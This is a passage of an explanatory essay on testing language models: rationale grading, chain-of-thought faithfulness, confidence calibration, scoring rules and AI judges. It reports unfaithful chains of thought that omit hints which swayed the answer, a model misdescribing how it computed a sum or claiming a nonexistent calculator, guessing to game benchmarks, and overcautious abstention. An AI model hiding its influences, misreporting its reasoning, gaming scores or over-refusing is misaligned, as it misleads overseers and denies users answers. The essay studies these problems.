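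A more recent test, *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), used a list of 55 misconceptions and several small models. Qwen3.5-9B did best, identifying the right misconception 54.5% of the time. Mistral-7B was best at noticing that a student had made a mistake, but it never named the right misconception more than 25.5% of the time. Both studies asked models to explain a student's answer rather than their own, but a short list should make the reason easier to pick in either case. A model can also choose whichever reason fits its answer, as some students do.

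Yan and colleagues developed a way to mark free rationales automatically. The model first answers a question without seeing the options. A second model then picks the option that matches this response. It sees only the response and the options, not the question, which makes it harder to correct the first model's mistakes.

On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Phi-4 scored 58.1% in the ordinary format but 47.5% when GPT-4o did the matching, apparently because the options had been helping it. A weaker model, Llama 3.1-8B, improved from 20.7% to 35.3%. Its ordinary score was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may have lost marks by giving answers in the wrong format. The change in score therefore doesn't measure only how much the options helped.

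Grading a rationale directly is riskier. *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) examined how models classify students' errors in maths tutoring. The most common wrong diagnosis was a "conceptual gap", whatever the real problem was. The models often gave a diagnosis without enough evidence, for example when a student's response broke off after two correct division facts. Some types of error had only six examples, so the details are uncertain. But the models shared the bias, so a majority vote among them wouldn't remove it.

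### Two probes for every question

The largest test of separate probes comes from *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, July 2026). Hallucination is the tendency of models to state false things fluently, and the paper examines whether models do this because they lack the facts they need or because they have them and fail to use them.

They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. One question describes a theoretical physicist who gave the Gibbs Lectureship, was a foreign member of the Royal Society and never received the Nobel Prize in Physics. The model has to choose between Albert Einstein and Edward Witten, and the correct answer is Witten. The two probes ask whether Einstein received the prize and whether Witten did. They asked the main question and each probe in separate conversations, without web search.

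The researchers tested four models, each with less and more reasoning. The percentages in the last two columns follow from their counts.

| Model and setting | Main question right | Both probes right, when the main answer was right | Both probes right, when the main answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 Chat | 63% | 62% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 89% | 83% | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 76% | 81% | 61% |
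| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 94% | 90% | 36% |
| GPT-5.2, low | 88% | 89% | 58% |
| GPT-5.2, high | 90% | 91% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 98% | 98% | 78% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 97% | 98% | 80% |

DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got both probes right on only 62.15% of the questions it answered correctly, the worst result of the eight settings. It got both probes right on 59.5% of all the questions, so a right answer is almost no evidence that it knew both facts. Gemini got both probes right on 98% of the questions it answered correctly, but it helped write the questions, which may have favoured it.

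The correct answer is always "yes" to one probe and "no" to the other. A model that gets exactly one right has therefore given the same answer about both scientists, which gives it no basis for choosing between them. DeepSeek V3.2 Chat got exactly one probe right on 1,133 questions and still chose the right scientist on 58.7% of them, slightly better than chance.

Some of these right answers may not be luck. A model might lean towards "yes" for both scientists but more strongly for Einstein. Asking it to choose between the two would show that difference, but two yes-or-no probes would miss it. Counting every such answer as a false positive is therefore too strict, as it was with the follow-ups to the Force Concept Inventory.

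In six of the eight settings, the model answered both probes correctly for more than half of the questions it got wrong. When Hu and colleagues put both scientists' profiles in the prompt, DeepSeek V3.2 Chat's error rate fell from 37.2% to 3.4%, and there were no errors in six settings. The models could compare facts given in the prompt, but often failed to apply facts that they could recall when asked directly.

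Hu and colleagues think that common associations in the training text outweigh the detail that decides the question. In their example, someone wants to visit a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Many models recommend walking because short distances are usually associated with walking, even though the car has to get there too.

They also offer a mathematical version, in which a model gives the shortcut answer if that answer's association is common enough in training. But to prove this, they assume that the wording of the question doesn't change the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. They had no access to the training text. They tested one simple version of the idea, that models favour the more famous scientist, and it failed, because all eight settings had fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one.

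### Defining a concept and using it

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that a good definition is better evidence of understanding than the answer to a yes-or-no question when it comes from a person, but not necessarily when it comes from a model. They argue that short tests work for people because people who misunderstand a concept make consistent mistakes. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to expose the mistake.

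In their formal version, an interpretation of a concept is a function f that marks every possible definition or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f\*, and H is the set of all interpretations that people might hold. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions S with the following property:

if f is in H and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

So a person who gets every question in S right must understand the concept. This holds only for interpretations in H. A model may interpret the concept in a way no person would, and it could then answer every question in S correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake villages. Two-tier tests have the same weakness, because their wrong options come from students' mistakes.

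To look for such cases, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to decide whether examples fitted the concept, produce their own examples, and edit examples to fit or not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a poem that broke it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

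When the models defined a concept correctly, they failed 40% of the time at producing examples and 40% at editing them. They misclassified about 27% of examples, which is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing.

Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a group of people, and relied instead on examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make. This is a serious gap, because a correct definition alone may be poor evidence of understanding in people too. A student can memorise a definition of Pareto optimality and be unable to construct an example, just as one can memorise that magnesium oxide is ionic. The researchers also tried requiring several correct classifications as well as the definition, but this made success on further examples only modestly more likely.

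They also tested whether models' answers were consistent. A model generated an example or a non-example of a concept, then classified it in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model. All of these models are now old, and the large difference between them suggests that this kind of inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models.

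*PotARCin* (2026) shows that the problem hasn't disappeared. It tested five models on puzzles in which they infer a rule from a few examples. The models wrote the rule as a computer program, which a tester can run, and then did other tasks that needed the same rule. When the program was right but another response was wrong, that response agreed with the program 21.1% of the time on one set of puzzles and 17.1% on a second. Low figures are almost inevitable, since a response that follows a correct program will usually be right. The useful finding is that models sometimes gave wrong responses despite writing a correct program, because a working program shows that the model had not simply misunderstood the rule.

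### Hints that change the answer

A rationale can be correct and still have little to do with how the model reached its answer. *Faithfulness* is the extent to which a stated rationale reflects what produced the answer. It matters most for reasoning models, which write out a series of steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. People who supervise these models would like to catch bad reasons by reading the steps.

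Researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in their tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer, so length is not evidence that an explanation is honest. Models rewarded in training for exploiting hints mentioned the hints less than 2% of the time.

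Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Each model answered every question without a hint and then again with each hint, which always pointed to a wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the answer changed to that option, which happened 10,276 times.

Young measured acknowledgment in two ways. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for phrases that referred to the hint, such as a mention of the professor, and counted any response containing one as an acknowledgment. A panel of three models then judged the remaining responses.

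| Hint | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

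The two methods differ most on the hint that gives a professor's opinion. A model can mention the opinion and then justify its answer on other grounds, which passes the phrase search but not the stricter judge, Claude Sonnet 4. Over all hints, the rate was 69.7% with the judge and 82.6% with the other method. Young writes that the ranking of the models is stable across the two methods, but some models change rank considerably. Qwen3.5-27B is seventh with the judge and first with the other method, while OLMo-3.1-32B is third with the judge and ninth with the other method.

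In Young's study, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints that influenced it, nearly twice the rate in the Anthropic study. Young's hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed. Each rate therefore describes how a model behaved on a particular test and can't serve as a general measure of its honesty.

The test also counts every switch to the hinted option as caused by the hint. An unsure model might sometimes switch after any change to the prompt, and would then have no influence from the hint to acknowledge. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how often this happens.

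A tester who reads only the final answer will miss most acknowledgments of the hint. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young interprets this as suppression. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked for exactly one answer, and a short reply has little room to explain how the model reached it.

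### How Claude added 36 and 59

Hint experiments can reveal an influence that a model left out of its explanation, but they can't show how it computed the answer. That requires looking inside the model. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, traces the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method identifies *features*, patterns of activity that correspond to recognisable ideas, and follows how they affect one another and the output.

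To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the sum at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said it added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, then added the tens, which is the method schools teach. They traced the calculation again in this conversation and found the same two paths and no carrying. Pair scoring would give full marks because the answer was right and the explanation was correct arithmetic, but the explanation didn't describe what the model had done.

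This need not be deception. The researchers point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do addition separately. It may have no access to its own method.

Claude gave this explanation after its answer. Steps that a model writes before its answer sometimes contribute to it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku had to find the square root of 0.64, the trace showed that it did use the square root of 64. When it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't do directly, it claimed to have used a calculator, but it had none, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

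In a third case, Claude had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the prompt suggested that the result was 4. It worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested result, the reasoning changed to match it. With the square root, a wrong suggestion didn't change the answer.

The researchers chose these cases because their method worked on them. They say the method often fails and can miss parts of a computation. The cases show that faithful and unfaithful reasoning both occur in one model, but not how common each is.

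### What a rationale is evidence for

A right answer with a right rationale shows that the model can produce an acceptable justification, but not that it used the reason it gave. If the item is new, the result also gives some reason to expect success on similar items. The best way to check whether the model used its stated reason is to change the question so that this reason leads to a different answer, for example by making the car and the truck speed up. This doesn't work for Claude's addition, because both methods give the same sum. Only examining the model's internals can show which method it used, though the difference hardly matters to someone who just needs the sum.

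If the answer is right but the rationale is wrong, the model may have reasoned badly, or it may have reasoned well and described its reasoning badly. A teacher would usually suspect bad reasoning in a student, but both are plausible for a model because it can learn to answer and to explain separately. Changing the question helps here too, because bad reasoning should eventually produce a wrong answer. Until such tests distinguish the two cases, the explanation isn't safe to rely on, even if the answers are.

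A model may regularly give a wrong answer with a right rationale, which in a student would look like a slip. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) asked models to judge definitions, some of which the researchers had falsified. Sometimes a model's reasoning identified the flaw, but the model still accepted the definition. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), one of the weaker models noted that the problem was impossible in eight replies, but five of these still gave numbers for a state that couldn't exist, such as the stress remaining in a beam after a load that would have made it collapse. Asking the same question many times shows whether such a failure is occasional or regular.

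When a model's answer and rationale are both wrong, the rationale is a useful clue to the error, but the model may have made it up to fit the answer. The evidence for something like a misconception is much stronger if the same wrong idea recurs in new conversations, with different wording, and predicts the model's errors on other questions.

If a model writes that it chose an answer because the professor did, the hint very probably mattered, but not mentioning the professor is much weaker evidence that the hint didn't matter. Suppose that a hint determines 30% of a model's answers, and that the model never credits the hint for the others. If the model acknowledges the hint in 25% of the answers the hint determined, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did, then an answer with no acknowledgment still has a 24% chance of being due to the hint. If the rate is 70%, about the average in Young's stricter count,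 the chance is 11%.

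## Measuring and scoring a language model's confidence

The simplest way to add a confidence tier to a model's test is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number. In *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning*, Nazzal (2026) had a model choose between two diagnoses and rate its confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt defined this rating as the chance that the chosen diagnosis was right, so the rating didn't depend on how the model interpreted the word "confident".

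A tester can also use probabilities that the model computes anyway. A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and before writing each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer is a single letter, the probability of that letter can serve as the confidence rating. This method requires the model's developer to make the probabilities available. It also works poorly for free-text answers, because the model may divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

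Another method is to ask the same question several times in separate conversations and see how often the answers agree. Models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so an unsure model will tend to give different answers. If 8 out of 10 responses give the same answer, the confidence rating is 80%. Ten responses take about ten times as much compute as one. Also, a model with something like a misconception may give the same wrong answer every time and get a rating of 100%.

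### Calibration and discrimination

To find a model's *calibration error*, the tester sorts its answers into bands by confidence, such as 80 to 90%, and compares the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b and N is the total number of answers. Zero is perfect.

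*Discrimination* is how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots the share of right answers rated above a confidence cut-off against the share of wrong answers rated above it, as the cut-off varies. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means the ratings separate right from wrong no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer is rated above every wrong one.

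A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Suppose three models each get 70 out of 100 questions right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination | Average Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% on every question | 0 | 0.5 | 0.21 |
| B | 99% when right, 90% when wrong | 0.28 | 1 | 0.24 |
| C | 90% on 60 questions (54 right), 40% on the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.79 | 0.15 |

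Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings don't help anyone decide which answers to check. Model B is badly overconfident when it is wrong, yet a user who knew its pattern of ratings could discard every answer rated below 95% and keep only right ones. A tester can often correct a model like B by trying it on questions with known answers and rescaling its ratings, but no similar correction works for A. The Brier penalty depends on both calibration and how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, and Model C does best on it.

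Nazzal asked GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to decide whether the patients in 45 invented cases had Alzheimer-type decline or cognitive problems caused by depression. The model saw each case in three versions of the prompt. Nine cases were evenly balanced and had no right answer, which left 108 responses to score. The model was right 93.5% of the time, with an average confidence of 78.4%, discrimination of 0.876 and a calibration error of 0.151. It was usually underconfident, but its ratings separated right answers from wrong ones well.

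The calibration error equals the gap between accuracy (93.5%) and average confidence (78.4%), which is possible only if the model was not overconfident in any confidence band. But in cases with moderate evidence for Alzheimer-type decline and some conflicting signs of depression, it was right only 44.4% of the time, with an average confidence of 72.8%. The calibration error does not show this because each band mixed these cases with easier ones that had similar ratings. On the evenly balanced cases, where confidence should be about 50%, it averaged between 64% and 71%, though the model always indicated that it needed more information. The discrimination figure is rough because only seven of the 108 responses were wrong.

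### Reasoning raises confidence

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) found in *Multiple Choice Questions* that asking a model to reason before it answers raises its confidence, and that the increase is larger for wrong answers than for right ones. They gave seven models more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. The models answered once with just a letter and once after at least three steps of reasoning, and the researchers measured confidence as the probability of the chosen letter. Average confidence rose with reasoning in all seven models.

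Calibration error rose in five of the seven models, from 0.11 to 0.28 in one small Llama model. It fell slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, presumably because reasoning made them right more often. On questions where a model chose the same option with and without reasoning, calibration error rose in all seven, so reasoning inflated confidence even when it didn't change the answer.

This is probably because the model's own reasoning is already part of the text it is continuing when it writes its letter. The letter's probability then measures how well it follows from that reasoning, so a wrong letter can get a high probability if bad reasoning leads to it.

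Reasoning can raise a model's confidence even when its answer doesn't follow from that reasoning. In one example, a model had to say which of four options is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom but then chose that option, which was the correct answer. Its confidence was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered without reasoning, so reasoning had made it more confident in a false positive. In another example, a model reasoned coherently to a wrong answer and gave it a probability of 94%, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. The probabilities may therefore still be of some use after reasoning, but a tester would need a much higher cut-off. Fu and colleagues tested older models, and current ones reason at much greater length.

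### Stated numbers and repeated samples

Repeated sampling avoids part of this problem because the model reasons afresh each time, and bad arguments may lead to different answers. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, compared the methods on 2,417 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs. These are their results for Llama-3.1-70B:

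| Source of the confidence rating | Answers right | Discrimination | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stated number, after reasoning | 48.7% | 0.686 | 0.271 |
| Agreement among ten answers without reasoning | 46.2% | 0.718 | 0.325 |
| Agreement among ten answers with reasoning | 57.2% | 0.766 | 0.161 |

Agreement among sampled answers separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's stated confidence did, with or without reasoning. But without reasoning, agreement had the worst calibration error of the three measures, because the model often repeated its mistakes. The comparison also favours sampling, which used ten times as many responses as stated confidence. A newer model might state better confidence numbers than Llama-3.1-70B, which dates from 2024.

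Sampling can also be used to rate each step of an argument, much as a four-tier test has separate ratings for the answer and the reason. Liu, Fu and Wu gave the model the correct breakdown of each question into steps and sampled each step ten times for each set of answers to the steps it depended on. They combined the results into a rating for the final answer. Discrimination rose to 0.795, but the calibration error was 0.206, worse than for ten reasoned answers. When the final answer was wrong, the error began at the step with the lowest confidence 70% of the time. Over half of the questions had only two steps, so a random guess would often have found the right step too. Still, the result suggests that low confidence in a step can show a tester where to look for a bad reason.

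### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

If developers train and select models using tests that give no credit for admitting doubt, better measurements of confidence won't make the models admit it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that such tests are an important reason models still state falsehoods confidently.

Kalai and colleagues trace the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a large collection of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. They prove that under certain assumptions, a well-calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least roughly the share of them that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a well-calibrated model should still get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. GPT-4 was well calibrated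 after this first stage, and less so after later reinforcement learning.

A model could avoid the errors by saying "I don't know", and later training could teach it to. But most tests count only right answers, so a model, like a student, loses nothing by guessing. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a mark on average. A model that always guesses when unsure therefore scores higher than an otherwise identical one that abstains.

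Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, allowed partial credit, but under its marking guide "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false statements. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) reports the same problem in four other well-known benchmarks. One of them, a set of school maths problems called GSM8K, is also used to train models. Any response that doesn't match the right number gets zero reward, so the model learns directly that abstaining gets no reward.

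The argument about scores is sound, but it doesn't show how much of the problem the scores cause. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which changing the tests changed a model. Some developers also seem willing to accept lower scores. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined to answer about half the questions.

### Stating the threshold in the question

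Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence threshold t to each question, along with a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer, the rule that makes answering worthwhile only above t. For a threshold of 75%, the model would learn from the prompt that a wrong answer costs 3 marks, a right one earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. (The paper gives this penalty as 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

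Most earlier tests that penalised wrong answers did not state the penalty in the instructions. Without it, the right level of caution is unclear, and different penalties will favour different models. If the prompt states the confidence threshold for answering, one model can be best at every threshold by adjusting when it answers. Kalai and colleagues also want the main benchmarks to state thresholds, including SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix faults in software. They think a few specialised hallucination tests will have little effect while the prominent benchmarks still reward guessing.

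Stating several thresholds also lets a tester check calibration without asking for a number. Suppose a well-calibrated model is 95% sure of its answers to 40 questions, 80% sure on another 30 and 30% sure on the last 30. These are its expected marks if it respects the threshold and if it ignores it:

| Threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer | Answers only above the threshold | Answers every question |
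|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 71 | 71 |
| 50% | 1 | 54 | 42 |
| 75% | 3 | 38 | −16 |
| 90% | 9 | 20 | −190 |

A model that follows the threshold answers fewer questions as the threshold rises, and a larger share of its answers are correct. Kalai and colleagues call this *behavioral calibration*. It works for software fixes and other long answers, where a correct response can be written in many ways. It handles partial knowledge less well, since a model that can only narrow a birthday down to autumn has to choose between giving an exact date and answering "I don't know".

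### Benchmarks that subtract marks

The best-known recent benchmark that penalises wrong answers is AA-Omniscience, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis. The original version had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). Models answer from memory, without web search. A right answer earns 1 mark, a wrong one loses 1, and abstentions and partly correct answers earn 0. The score is the total as a percentage of the number of questions, so it ranges from −100 to 100.

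This penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%, but the prompt doesn't state one. The prompt quoted in *Beyond Confidence* (2026) says only that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. A model that followed this instruction might abstain even when it was 70% sure, which would lower its expected score.

At the launch in November 2025, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth. GPT-5 answered 39% of questions correctly, one of the two highest accuracies, but it answered 81% of the rest wrongly, so its score was about −10. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% correctly but 26% of the rest wrongly, for a score of about −6. Claude 4.1 Opus had the top score, 4.8.

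Scores are now much higher, even though Artificial Analysis made the test harder in October 2026 by removing questions that had become too easy. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy listed, at 68%. By mid-November, GPT-6.2 Astra had the second-highest accuracy, behind Claude Fable 5.2, according to the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

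As Kalai and colleagues warned, how models rank depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Fable 5.1 got about 68% of the questions right, and the published figures imply that it got about 22% wrong, which is more than two-thirds of the rest. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong. With no penalty, Fable 5.1 scores 68 and Gemini 59. If each wrong answer loses one mark, Gemini scores 54 and Fable 5.1 scores 46. The two are level at a penalty of about half a mark. A user who can easily check answers might therefore prefer Fable 5.1, and one who can't might prefer Gemini.

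A prominent general ranking also penalizes wrong answers. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's Intelligence Index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers when the model doesn't get the question right. With this combination, how likely a guess must be to be right before it raises the index varies from model to model. For a model that gets 60% of questions right and 20% wrong, the threshold is about 77%. For one that gets 20% right and 40% wrong, it is about 48%, so a prompt couldn't state a single threshold that was correct for both models.

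### Training with the Brier rule

Developers can also put the scoring rule into the training itself. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, note that almost all successful reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards a model only for being right, which often worsens its calibration and makes it hallucinate more on other kinds of problem. They had models state a confidence r with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the usual reward:

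reward = x − (r − x)²

As before, x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance p of being right, the model gets the highest expected reward by reporting p as its confidence. That reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could give an absurd answer, state 0% confidence and lose nothing, whereas an honest attempt with a 20% chance of being right would lose 0.16 on average. Adding the mark for a right answer makes the honest attempt worth 0.04 on average, while the absurd answer is still worth 0. The logarithmic penalty is too harsh to use in the same formula. It would make the honest attempt worth 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so the model would score higher by being wrong on purpose.

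Damani and colleagues report that their method improved both accuracy and calibration. They also used the model's stated confidence to improve the final answers further, so stated confidence can be useful alongside repeated samples.

Other developers reward abstention directly, giving "I don't know" a lower reward than a right answer but a higher one than a wrong answer. *KARL* (2026) found that existing methods of this kind made models abstain more but significantly reduced their accuracy. In one training setup, a model soon abstained on every question. This can happen when most of a model's early answers are wrong, because abstaining is then the quickest way to raise the average reward. *KARL*'s own method takes account of what the model knows as training proceeds. On a set of factual questions, it cut the hallucination rate by 38.6% and raised accuracy by 4.0% for a Llama 3.1 model. For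 a Qwen2.5 model, it cut the hallucination rate by 20.3% and raised accuracy by 3.3%.

### Ignored penalties, needless abstention and unfamiliar questions

Students respond to a penalty because they want the marks, but a model gains nothing from its test score. A stated penalty therefore affects a model's answers only if training has taught it to adjust to the penalty. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. They do not settle whether existing models adjust properly to a numerical threshold.

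A model that answers too often may be ignoring the penalty or overestimating its accuracy. Asking for its confidence helps to distinguish these causes. If it reports 30% confidence and still answers when the threshold is 75%, it is ignoring the threshold. If it reports 90% and is usually wrong, it is poorly calibrated, and a larger penalty in the prompt probably won't help.

Models can also become too cautious. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing. The instruction stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini from giving unsupported answers, but both then declined 10% of the questions they had enough evidence to answer. The test had only 50 questions.

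A model can abstain often without being too cautious. In *KGHaluBench*, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave acceptable answers 38.8% of the time, but Llama gave false ones 30% of the time and Gemma 59%. Nearly all of the difference came from questions that Llama declined. To find out whether a model abstains too often, a tester can ask the declined questions again and insist on an answer. If the model is then right more often than the threshold requires, it was too cautious.

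Good calibration may also hold only for questions like those the model trained on. Suppose a model has learned to state 80% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time. If it still states 80% on a harder set where it is right 40% of the time, its calibration error rises from 0 to 0.4. Nazzal's mixed cases are a small example, since the ratings for almost all the other cases were too low. Testing on whole subjects kept out of training would expose the problem better than testing on a random share of held-out questions. A more capable model won't necessarily do better either. When Nazzal compared several GPT models on the same cases, the newer or stronger ones weren't always better at giving higher confidence to their right answers than to their wrong ones.

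## Testing AI judges on the reason as well as the verdict

When an AI judge compares two responses, its verdict on which is better can serve as the answer tier of a two-tier item, and its rationale as the reason tier. Developers usually check only the verdict, which a judge can get right by guessing or by preferring longer responses.

The difficulty is deciding which reasons count as correct. On the magnesium oxide item, the test's author lists four reasons and marks one as correct. For most pairs of responses, nobody has written such a list, and a response can be better for several reasons at once.

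### Matching a judge's reasons to human reasons

One solution is to compare the judge's reasons with the reasons people gave for the same choice. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, call the resulting measure *rationale consistency*. They took 1,000 response pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts chose the better of two responses and explained why.

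GPT-5 first split the experts' explanations into separate points, leaving out repetition and vague remarks. This produced three to seven points per pair, and 4.4 on average. The judge then listed its own reasons in order of importance and gave a verdict. Another model compared the two lists and scored each possible match from 0 to 1. A reason that named the same fault with the same evidence scored 1, and a vague reason scored 0. Each of the judge's reasons could match only one human point, so one broad complaint couldn't count several times. For one pair of responses,

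rationale consistency = highest possible total of match scores ÷ number of human points

The judge's overall score is the average over all pairs.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for a product called Tips, built on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit 100". The experts preferred the second of two responses. Two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3, reached the same verdict, but their reasons had little in common:

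| Human point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| The first response leaves out the product's name | Missed | Found |
| The first response uses hashtags, which don't suit the advertisements | Missed | Missed |
| The first response goes over 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| The second response leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0% | 75% |

o3-mini liked the second response's emojis and clear labels. It also approved of the heading, which announced that the advertisements were under 100 characters, and criticised the first response for not mentioning the limit. It doesn't seem to have counted anything. If the heading had been false, o3-mini would presumably have given the same verdict for the same reason, and the verdict might then have been wrong.

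The example also shows a weakness of rationale consistency, which measures whether a judge's reasons agree with human reasons. That is not quite the same as measuring whether the reasons are good. The user didn't say whether the limit was 100 characters or 100 words, and the first response's advertisements exceed 100 characters only if the hashtags count. A judge that took the limit to mean words would lose a point for a reasonable interpretation.

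Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and the best scored only about 0.4. Many models with nearly equal verdict accuracy differed widely on reasons. o3-mini's verdicts were about as accurate as o3's, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash matched Gemini 3 Pro on verdicts but scored well below it on reasons.

The measure seems stable. Two different models did the matching and gave almost identical scores. The ranking of judges also stayed much the same on 207 pairs of creative writing that other people had annotated, with a rank correlation of 0.85. But it is still unclear how high a good judge should score. The human points can combine the comments of several experts, so a single expert would probably miss some of them too. The judges could also give only a fixed number of reasons, such as five, while some pairs had six or seven human points. Because the average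 includes wrong verdicts, a score of 0.4 doesn't mean that 60% of the right verdicts had wrong reasons.

Wang and colleagues call a right verdict with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". AI safety researchers usually use that term for a model that behaves well during training in order to hide different goals. Nothing in o3-mini's remarks about emojis suggests that it was hiding anything. "False positive" describes the same failure without implying a motive.

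### Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together

The researchers also used the human points to train judges. In ordinary training, a judge gets a reward of 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. They multiplied this by a second reward for the reasons:

reward = verdict reward × reason reward

This is pair scoring with partial credit for the reasons. A judge earns nothing if its verdict is wrong, however good its reasons, or if none of its reasons match.

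The reason reward also depends on the order of the list. For each reason that matches a human point, the researchers calculated the share of reasons up to and including it that matched. They added up these shares and divided by the number of human points. Suppose there are four human points and the judge gives five reasons. If its first, second and fourth reasons match, the reward is (1 + 1 + 3/4)/4 = 0.69. If the last three match instead, the reward is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. A judge therefore gains by putting its most important reasons first, and loses little by adding weak ones at the end.

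The researchers trained two Qwen3 models with each kind of reward and tested them on two benchmarks that score only verdicts:

| Model and benchmark | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, RM-Bench | 83.6% | 86.7% |
| Smaller model, JudgeBench | 70.0% | 79.1% |
| Larger model, RM-Bench | 84.9% | 87.1% |
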